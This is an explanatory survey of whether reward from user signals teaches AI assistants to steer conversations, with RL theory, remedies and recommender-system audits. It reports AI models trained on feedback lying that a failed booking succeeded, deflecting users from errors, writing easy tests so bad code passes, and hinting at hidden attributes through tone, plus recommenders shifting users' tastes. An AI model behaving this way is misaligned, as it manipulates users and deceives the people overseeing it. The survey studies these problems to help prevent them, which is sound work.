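# Do AI Assistants Learn to Steer Conversations Toward Topics That Earn Reward?

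## What steering toward rewarded topics means and what would show it

An AI assistant steers a conversation when it leads the user toward a subject, a tone, a longer exchange or an ending that the user did not ask for. Suppose a user asks where to enter freelance income on a tax form. The assistant tells her the right line and lists the expenses she can deduct, then says that tax season can be stressful and asks how she is coping. The user had not mentioned stress, but she answers, and fifteen minutes later they are discussing her marriage.

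Many developers tune their assistants on signals from users, such as ratings or heart-shaped reactions, and some subjects and tones earn more of these signals than others. An assistant tuned this way might learn to bring those subjects up. The closing question about coping could result from such learning, but it could also have several other causes.

The assistant may have been acting out of care. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its assistant Claude should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues discuss a user who needs some code fixed or their boss will fire them. They write that Claude might notice the user's stress and consider whether to address it. Although many people dread tax forms, the tax-form user gave the assistant less evidence of stress.

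Apparent steering could be a verbal habit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new model for ChatGPT, describes the previous model as sometimes "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". When asked why someone couldn't find love in San Francisco, the older model began by assuring the user that they were not broken. OpenAI cut back on such phrases but did not explain how the model had picked them up.

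An assistant may also ask the question because somebody wrote it into its instructions. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and used its prompt to give it a goal for each conversation, so its steering did not require reward. They told its 22 users about the goals only in interviews after a month of chatting. Some users had felt pushed when Day kept probing a subject, and they took its abrupt changes of topic as an attempt to take over.

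The last possibility is that replies ending in a personal question earned more reward during training, which made such endings more common, even after questions about tax. The reply would be the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know how the developer trained the assistant, and ideally needs a second assistant that differs only in its training.

### How user signals get into training

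A chat assistant begins as a language model that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it to imitate good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them according to a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

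Nobody in this loop has to specify what made a response good. If replies that end with a personal question score higher, the update makes such replies more likely, whether or not anyone at the company wanted more personal questions.

Because people cannot rate every reply that a model writes in training, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating. In the older arrangement it learns from paid raters who compare pairs of replies under written guidelines. Developers often combine several scores, and in the simplest version the total reward for a reply is a weighted sum:

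R = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user signal

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each score counts. Even a small w₃ can affect steering substantially. If two answers to the tax question are equally correct and safe and differ only in the last sentence, their first two terms are equal, so the user signal alone determines which answer training reinforces.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list three reasons for developers to want that third term: user feedback costs the company nothing, user satisfaction and engagement fit its commercial interests, and individual feedback lets a model adapt to each person. Another argument is that user feedback may better represent what ordinary users care about, since paid raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote.

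User feedback can take many forms. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta by Han, Chen and colleagues, lists thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. The researchers trained on heart reactions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) treats a user's follow-up message as guidance for rewriting the reply that prompted it. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads the user's reaction and turns it into a score of 100 for a reply that is exactly right, 80 for an acceptable one, 20 for one that needs adjusting, and 0 for a wrong one.

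These signals would push an assistant in different ways. Rewarding continued conversation favors ending a reply with an open question. Scoring the sentiment of the next message favors whatever puts people in a good mood, and counting next-day returns favors giving them a reason to come back. Small design choices also matter. One version of the scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* does not count thanks as a clear verdict if they are for the assistant's effort rather than its result. If the tax-form user replied "that's kind of you to ask", a sentiment score would go up, but a scorer following those instructions would disregard the remark.

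User signals also influence AI systems outside the training loop. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT‑4o because users who had tried it liked it, although some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. A shorter account from the company, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to "too much" focus on short-term feedback. So a company can select for a rewarded habit by choosing which version to release. It can also leave the model as it is, generate several replies to each message, and send the one that a reward model scores highest, a method known as sample and rerank.

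Measures that a company monitors but does not use as reward are also relevant. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company does not judge success by time spent, but it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. This does not mean that return visits enter the reward, but they could still affect which model the company keeps.

### Subject, emotional register, continuation and closure

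The tax-form conversation moved from deductions to a marriage. A change of subject like this is the most visible kind of steering and the easiest to count. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) gives a small example of how reward can also keep a conversation on one subject. Two simulated characters chat, and one has the goal of learning about the other's work. A model rewarded for progress toward that goal kept returning to the other character's cases with injured animals. Without that reward, the chat turned into an exchange of compliments.

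Emotional register is the tone of a conversation, such as cheerful, intimate, grave or provocative. It can change while the topic stays the same. An assistant could explain the same line of a tax form briskly, sympathetically or with alarm. OpenAI's older model often used phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath.", which change the mood of a conversation but not its topic. A study that tracks only topics would miss these changes.

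An assistant steers toward continuation when it gives the user a reason to keep talking or to return that goes beyond what the request called for. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI conversations, lists examples in its grading instructions: cliffhangers that hold back information the assistant could give at once, loose threads for next time, remarks that make the user feel guilty for having been away, and offers to be always available. Milder forms appear in ordinary products. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update that reduced teaser-style phrasing in ChatGPT, such as "You'll never believe…", and in May it replaced that model with one that asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. The release notes describe these habits but not their cause.

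Here a difference in vocabulary can mislead. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, use "conversational steering" for any follow-up question or request for information at the end of a reply. By that definition an assistant steers when it asks which country the freelance income came from, even if it can't answer without knowing. The narrower sense leaves such questions out, so counts made under the broad definition are an upper limit at best. (Neither sense has anything to do with "activation steering", in which researchers edit a model's internal states.)

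An assistant can also steer a conversation toward its end, wrapping up warmly while the user still has something to ask. If people tend to reward farewells, as they did in Meta's work with heart reactions, a model can earn more reward by saying goodbye early. Steering toward reward is therefore broader than the usual picture of a chatbot maximizing engagement, and its direction depends on the reward signal.

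### The three links

A claim that an assistant has learned to steer toward rewarded topics contains three smaller claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Reward gap: replies on one topic, or in one tone, earn more reward on average than replies on another.
2. Learned shift: training on that reward changes what the model says, so that it produces more of the rewarded topic or tone.
3. Moved conversation: conversations go where they would not have gone with a differently trained assistant.

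A reward gap between topics can be measured from a record of conversations, but it doesn't show that raising a topic would increase reward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. For a developer who rewarded length, that would be a large gap. But people who want a long, intimate talk may be the ones who bring up romance, in which case an assistant would gain little by raising the subject with everybody else. A better test compares two replies at the same point in the same conversation. For the tax-form user, it would measure whether she sends more messages if the assistant asks how she is coping than if it stops at the deductions.

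To show a learned shift, researchers need two versions of a model that differ only in the reward. Comparing this year's product with last year's can't isolate the reward's effect, because developers change many things at once. The April 2025 update to GPT‑4o combined a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Even with full access to its training records, OpenAI could say only that each change "may have played a part" in the result.

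Even a clear shift in the model's replies may not change where conversations go, because users also choose what to talk about. They can ignore the question about coping and ask about deductions again. Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT users ignored the model's closing suggestions more often than they followed them. Evidence that conversations changed therefore has to include what users go on to talk about, how their tone changes, and when they leave. The cleanest design assigns real users at random to the two versions and compares where their conversations end up.

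One link can also be present without another. A gap may produce no shift if the user signal carries too little weight or if another term in the reward counteracts it. Conversations can shift without a gap, as Day's did under written instructions. Most studies show only one or two of the links. Conversation logs rarely come with a history of how the developer trained the model, and laboratory experiments control the training but tend to use simulated users.

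### Sycophancy and persuasion

Steering is easy to confuse with two better-known behaviors, sycophancy and excessive engagement. Anthropic defines sycophancy as telling users "what they want to hear, rather than what is true and helpful". A sycophantic assistant follows the user's lead, and might assure the tax-form user that her holiday counts as a business expense because she plainly hopes it does. An assistant that steers leads the conversation itself, and everything it says about the tax form may be accurate. Anthropic lists excessive engagement separately from sycophancy among the things Claude should avoid.

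Persuasion changes a belief or a decision. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for instance, measures whether participants come to agree with the assistant's answer. The tax-form user believes what she believed before but is now talking about something else, so a measure of persuasion would show no effect.

Steering, sycophancy and persuasion often mix in practice. OpenAI said its GPT‑4o update validated users' doubts and fueled their anger. Agreeing with an angry person in a way that makes them angrier is sycophancy, but it also shifts the emotional tone of the conversation. The three are easier to separate in an experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which an assistant tries to book a ticket for a simulated user, the booking tool fails out of the user's sight, and users give poor feedback when they hear about errors. After training on that feedback,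 the assistant sometimes lied that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked whether the user was sure about New York in such weather, using persuasion to change the subject. And sometimes it kept requesting details as if nothing had failed. This last tactic is the closest to steering alone, because the assistant keeps the conversation away from the error without flattering the user or arguing for anything. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a good score is weak evidence that an assistant does not steer.

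Leading a conversation can be legitimate. *ProactiveEval* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that take the initiative, gives higher marks to those that guide a user step by step to a target. As a working distinction, a redirection is legitimate if it serves the user's own aims or safety, is done openly, and is dropped when the user declines, unless safety requires the assistant to persist. An assistant is steering toward reward when it redirects the conversation because doing so raises a score, whether or not the redirection meets any of those conditions.

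## Theory: when reward makes changing the subject pay

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common, but developers do not usually let a model pursue reward without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model's replies move away from those of the model they started with. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model that moves too far produces text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, and may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

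### How much a small advantage grows

This problem has an exact solution. For any given prompt, the best model gives each reply the probability

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) takes a few lines. For one prompt, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between the new model and the distribution in the formula. The new model has no effect on Z, and a divergence cannot fall below zero, so the objective peaks when the new model matches the formula exactly. The result is older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory and statistical physics, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered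 it.

Suppose the starting model ends 2% of its answers to tax questions by asking how the user is coping, and that these replies earn 1 point more than the rest. The odds of the habit are 2 to 98, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 the multiplier is about 7.4, and the habit rises to about 13% of replies. At β = 0.25 the multiplier is about 55, and the habit rises to about 53%. The learned shift therefore can't be predicted from the reward gap without knowing β. A gap of 0.1 at β = 0.05 would have the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 0.5.

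The effect of reward also depends on the starting model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the starting model would never write a reply, that reply has a prior probability of zero, and no reward can raise it. Personal questions are common in human conversation, so the starting model probably gives them some probability, which reward can raise.

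Real training only approximates this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Some recent recipes omit the penalty, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools. The percentages above are therefore best read as a guide to how quickly a small habit can grow, not as a forecast for any particular product.

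### Why a popular topic is not enough

Suppose users give higher ratings in conversations about relationships than in conversations about tax. Training on those ratings will not necessarily make an assistant bring up relationships, because each prompt has its own Z in the formula. If every reply to a certain prompt earns 0.20 more because people enjoy the subject, the factor exp(0.20/β) appears in every reply's score and also in Z, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the best model unchanged.

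Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, builds the cancellation into each update. As the Chinese company DeepSeek describes it in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model writes several replies to the same question, and each reply's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three plain answers to the tax question earn 0.30 each and a fourth that ends with a personal question earns 0.34, the plain answers each score −0.58 and the fourth scores +1.73. The scores would be the same for a prompt about marriage where every reply earned 0.20 more.

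A difference in reward between replies to the same prompt does count. For the tax-form user, it matters whether asking about coping earns more than leaving the question out. Dividing by the standard deviation can make even a tiny difference matter. If the personal question had earned 0.304 instead of 0.34, its score would still have been +1.73. In practice, replies also differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect.

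The cancellation is less reliable in practice than in theory. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows that PPO, an older and very common training algorithm, can produce different models from two reward functions that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt. PPO has to learn a separate estimate of the expected reward for each prompt, and errors in that estimate affect the updates.

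User feedback is another way for a reply's topic to affect its reward. Williams and colleagues note that companies mostly collect thumbs up or down on single replies, without a second reply to the same prompt for comparison. A reward model trained on such data could learn to associate talk of relationships with high ratings, and then score a tax answer higher for mentioning relationships, even if people with tax questions dislike it. The assistant would then be steering toward relationships to earn reward that doesn't reflect what these users prefer.

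### When reward covers the whole conversation

Suppose training now adds up the rewards over a two-turn conversation instead of treating each reply separately, as it has so far. A plain answer to the tax question earns 0.30, and so does a plain answer to the user's next question. An answer that steers toward the user's personal life earns 0.28, because the digression annoys some people. The next reply then earns 0.50 for the half of users who follow the change of subject and 0.30 for the half who stay with tax.

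| First reply | Reward now | Average reward next turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tax answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Answer that steers | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

Steering lowers reward by 0.02 on the first turn and raises it by 0.10 on the second, so training on the total would reinforce it, while training on single replies would discourage it. Steering would still break even if only one user in ten followed the suggestion, rather than half. Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT users tend to ignore closing suggestions, but that tendency alone would not make such suggestions lower the total reward.

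Developers can give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The plain answer then earns a total of 0.30 + 0.30γ, and the steering answer earns 0.28 + 0.40γ. Steering earns more reward when 0.10γ exceeds 0.02, which happens when γ is above 0.2. According to *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), training from human feedback conventionally uses a factor of 1. That convention applies to steps within a single reply rather than turns of a conversation, but a developer who also used a factor of 1 across turns would be far above the threshold.

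The exponential formula also carries over to multiple steps. In the version derived in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), the expected total reward from a reply onward replaces that reply's immediate reward. If β is 0.05, 2% of first replies steer initially, and the second replies stay fixed, then rewarding only the first turn cuts steering to a little over 1% of first replies, while rewarding the whole conversation raises it to about 9%.

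The protection from comparing replies to the same prompt also weakens. Suppose training compares several whole conversations that all open with the tax question. The comparison cancels out the effect of the shared opening on reward, but not the effect of later subjects, which differ between conversations. If the conversations that ended up on her marriage have the highest total rewards, they get the highest scores, and so does the early question that led there.

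In this example the user's tastes stay fixed and only the subject changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider a system that can also change what a person likes. Their imaginary user, Bob, does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points by showing him one, but he then comes to value them at 100 points each. Over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximizes his ratings, each based on his tastes at the time, always shows him conspiracy theories. An assistant could gain reward in the same way if talking about her marriage once led a user to prefer that subject.

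### How common conversation-level reward is

Research on multi-turn training has grown quickly, and most of it aims at assistants that finish tasks. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents against a simulated user. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every response in a sequence of actions the reward for the whole sequence. *UserRL* (2025) tests several ways of assigning credit, one of which adds discounted future rewards to each turn so that early turns get credit for the later rewards they make possible. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a model practices social conversation by playing every participant and is rewarded based on how the conversation ends.

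*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) is the closest of these to commercial steering. It treats a conversation with a customer as a series of decisions and gives a resolved issue or a purchase as examples of what to reward. If purchases are rewarded, an early reply that moves a customer from a complaint to a product gets credit if the customer buys.

None of this shows how developers train the chat assistants most people use. Some multi-turn research still evaluates one reply at a time. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), for example, samples several replies to the same conversation history and compares them. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the techniques then in use maximized only short-term outcomes. Researchers now commonly use conversation-level reward, but the share of consumer products trained with it is unknown.

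The incentive to steer is also hard to learn from. A single score at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which reply earned it. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) begins training with short conversations for this reason. Per-turn rewards can help, but Modecrua and colleagues found that badly designed ones lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points. In the tax example, the advantage of 0.08 is small next to the difference between a user who follows and one who doesn't, so a model would need many conversations to learn from it, and the incentive can exist for a long time before the model learns to steer.

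### The loop outside training

A developer who rewards only single replies may still shift what people talk about, even if no reply changes the subject. After a release, the developer collects new conversations and trains on them. If people who like to discuss relationships enjoy the assistant and return, while those with tax questions go elsewhere, the next batch of data contains more about relationships. The model then improves at that subject and attracts more people who want to discuss it.

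Choosing between versions of an assistant by average reward adds stronger pressure toward steering. Suppose two versions give equally good replies, earning 0.30 on tax and 0.50 on relationships. One version gets 20% of its messages about relationships, so its average reward is 0.34. The other has nudged its users until the share is 40%, so its average is 0.38. A company that keeps the version with the higher average will keep the one that steered, even though its replies are no better. The higher reward for relationships cancels out when comparing replies to the same prompt, but it counts in full when comparing versions that received different mixes of prompts.

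Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named this problem and devised a test for it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behavior. It can be welcome, as when an effective collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. The researchers worried that a system designed to make better predictions might instead improve its score by changing its users. An incentive to do so may stay "hidden", with the learner behaving as though it did not exist, until a change in the training setup reveals it.

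Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. In this version, an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but takes a full point off the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should consider only the current round and defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperating here means giving up some reward now for more later, as an assistant does when it gives up a little reward to move a user to a subject that earns more.

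Ordinary training passed almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, although each agent still learned only from its current reward. One reason is that the outer loop judged agents over longer periods. But some populations failed even when it judged them after every round, and a small example shows how. Five agents cooperate and earn 0 each. One switches to defection, earns ½, and is copied over a neighbor. In the next round, the copy earns ½ because the neighbor had cooperated, while the original earns −½ because it had defected. The original is then replaced, so defectors keep earning the most but never take over the population.

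Failures also occurred without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero. The agent usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the benefits of earlier cooperation, and the estimated value of cooperating wrongly included those benefits. Without a contrived starting point, the agents always defected.

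The comparison with product development is loose. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent selection to get high rates of failure, whereas a company choosing among a few versions before each launch applies much weaker pressure. Their game also offers only two moves. Still, it shows that training a system with a short horizon does not guarantee short-sighted behavior if someone then selects among versions by their results. The same outer loop also increased the drift in users' interests in a simulated news recommender.

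### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for the two-turn problem is to reward only the current turn. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), makes up for the missing foresight by training a model on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer judges without seeing what actually follows. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the training incentive to control later states and rewards. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that bad code passed. With the same rewards, their method produced code that did better on a separate set of good tests.

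The overseer's ignorance of outcomes was essential. In another experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing nationality and then decide on them. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of a model made from the summaries, the trained model learned to hint at nationality through their tone. Similarly, an overseer who approved a question about coping because similar questions had led to longer chats would bring back the incentive to steer the conversation.

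A short horizon also discourages helpful actions whose benefit comes later. Suppose the assistant asks which country the freelance income came from. The question may irritate the user now but lead to a much better answer on the next turn. Its rewards could match those in the table, 0.28 followed by 0.40, so it can't be distinguished from steering by reward alone. An overseer can approve one question and reject the other, but the result then depends on the overseer's judgment. The MONA researchers expect their method to earn less reward than ordinary training and do not recommend it for current systems. The method also doesn't remove the incentive for misbehavior that is rewarded immediately, as it would be if the question about coping earned a heart reaction right away. Carroll and colleagues add that a shorter horizon can create new incentives to influence people while removing others.

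Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose keeping the long horizon but blocking one route to reward. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be like. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Training then scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. In their example, an agent can take a long path for 1 point, or push a person into a river and take a short path for 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but if the calculation holds the person's position fixed, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. It still takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason.

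In the tax conversation, the delicate part would be what the user wants to talk about. The calculation would assume that she stays with tax whichever answer she gets, so steering would be worth 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58, less than the plain answer's 0.60. The assistant could still follow her if she raised her marriage herself. A developer choosing between versions could apply a rough form of the idea by weighting both versions' scores to the same mix of subjects. In the earlier example, both would then score 0.34.

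It is difficult to know what the user would have said otherwise. For effects that run over several steps, experiments generally cannot establish this without further assumptions, although a simulation can. Someone also has to draw up a causal model of the conversation and decide which parts are delicate, a choice the researchers consider ethically complicated. If every change of subject counts as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for the later benefits of persuading a user with chest pain to stop discussing tax and call a doctor.

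Removing an incentive does not remove side effects. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that behavior not aimed at changing it rarely does harm. When the three researchers tried their objective on a simulated recommender, users' tastes drifted more slowly, but they still drifted because users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

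## Recommender systems: what engagement ranking does to content and users

Recommender systems choose the posts in a social media feed and the videos that YouTube suggests next. Many rank items by the engagement they are likely to get. Researchers have studied recommender systems for much longer than they have studied chat assistants tuned on user signals. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

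The three links apply to recommender systems with small changes. A reward gap exists if some kinds of post get more engagement than others. The learned shift becomes a feed that contains more of those posts because the system ranks by engagement. Instead of moved conversations, researchers look for people who watch, follow or believe things they otherwise would not.

It is hard to know what people would have done without recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. A click count would attribute that visit to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts had attributed roughly 10–30% of site activity and revenue to recommendations, which was probably too much.

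### Simulated users whose tastes can change

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating people's opinions to raise long-term engagement. They define it by comparing the trained system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect what users want later. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the trained system exploits user tampering.

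In the tax-form conversation, this definition separates two reasons an assistant might ask the user how she is coping. The question might earn a heart reaction right away, or it might give her a taste for personal subjects, which then earn more reward. If its questions could not change her tastes, an assistant that asks for the first reason would still ask, but one that asks only for the second would not.

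In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user on the strong left initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's leaning. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter before switching to left-wing ones, and did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it could not polarize, the kind of articles they already liked.

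Showing this left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If eight such articles brought the user to the limit, the system would lose 2.4 expected clicks and then gain 5.25 over the last 15 articles. The two-turn tax conversation involved the same kind of trade-off between immediate and later reward.

The trade increases total clicks only because the researchers designed the simulation so that opposing articles polarize users. They drew on studies of social media, but the evidence is mixed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, cite one field experiment in which seeing more from the other side increased polarization and another in which it reduced it. Even in the simulation, tampering earned only about as many clicks as a crude strategy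 that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Repeated training runs still produced the tampering strategy, and an engineer who checked only total clicks would not have noticed.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies how recommenders change what users want. It compares a recommender that maximizes engagement at each step with one that maximizes it over a whole session. The long-horizon recommender drew simulated users toward the same narrow range of tastes and earned 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. The researchers then scored the items users chose by the tastes those users had started with. The long-horizon recommender's total was −0.08, which means its users gained nothing by their original standards,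 while the short-sighted one's was 1.99.

As a remedy, the researchers also rewarded the recommender for items that suited users' original tastes and for items that suited the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations, a stand-in for natural change. With both rewards added, the long-horizon recommender's score by original tastes rose to 6.21 and its engagement fell to 5.28. That is a 30% drop in engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and it leaves the recommender with less engagement than the short-sighted one. The remedy also worked when they trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, which matters because a company can't observe its users' tastes directly.

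The user model in this simulation also makes manipulation rewarding. Simulated users adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, and their choices are more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, so a system gets more reward by moving them to the predictable regions. The researchers acknowledge choosing a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on this incentive. Both simulations therefore show a system learning to shift users' tastes, but they assume that some tastes yield more reward than others and that users are easy to change.

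### What Twitter's ranking selected

There is good evidence of a reward gap on real platforms, though not for every kind of divisive post. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sensational, moralizing, toxic or hostile posts got more engagement, including a field experiment that gave causal evidence for toxic posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X (formerly Twitter) got more engagement than other posts, but those expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes got no more than moderate political posts.

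A feed may be full of angry posts because its user follows angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) accounted for this in their audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, which were shown in random order.

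The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely ratings usually vary), and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt angrier and worse about their opponents after reading the engagement-ranked tweets. But they felt slightly happier too, so the ranking seems to have favored strong emotion in general, not only anger.

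Twitter's internal experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But when people were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Overall, they rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 SD.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each person from the tweets that person said they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking users what they want can therefore correct one bias in a feed without correcting another.

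The audit is direct evidence that a system ranking by engagement selects angrier posts than a chronological feed does. It does not fully isolate the effect of the reward, because a chronological feed is not a ranking system trained on a different reward. Twitter's algorithm could also draw on accounts the user did not follow, which may explain part of the difference. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the ranking rule and let participants' behavior update the rankings. Giving active engagement a large weight and personalizing the results shifted what people consumed toward more extreme and like-minded content. The experiment changed both features at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

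### Separating YouTube's pull from the viewer's taste

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers toward extreme political videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing what people watched with what they would have watched by following recommendations alone.

The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

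On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that, if anything, the recommender has a moderating influence.

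Their conclusion applies only to YouTube since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm. YouTube said the changes had cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%, so the earlier system may have behaved differently.

A more basic limit is that this method can't detect user tampering, because a bot has no tastes to change. The bot that copies a person plays the recorded videos regardless of what appears on the homepage. If recommendations had already changed what the person wanted, the comparison would count those changed tastes as the person's own.

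The study also mainly measured political leaning, but engagement ranking may affect other qualities of what people watch. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another YouTube audit in which happier videos increasingly replaced sad and negative ones as researchers followed the recommendations. Twitter's ranking favored anger, so the emotions a recommender promotes can differ between platforms.

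### Experiments on real feeds

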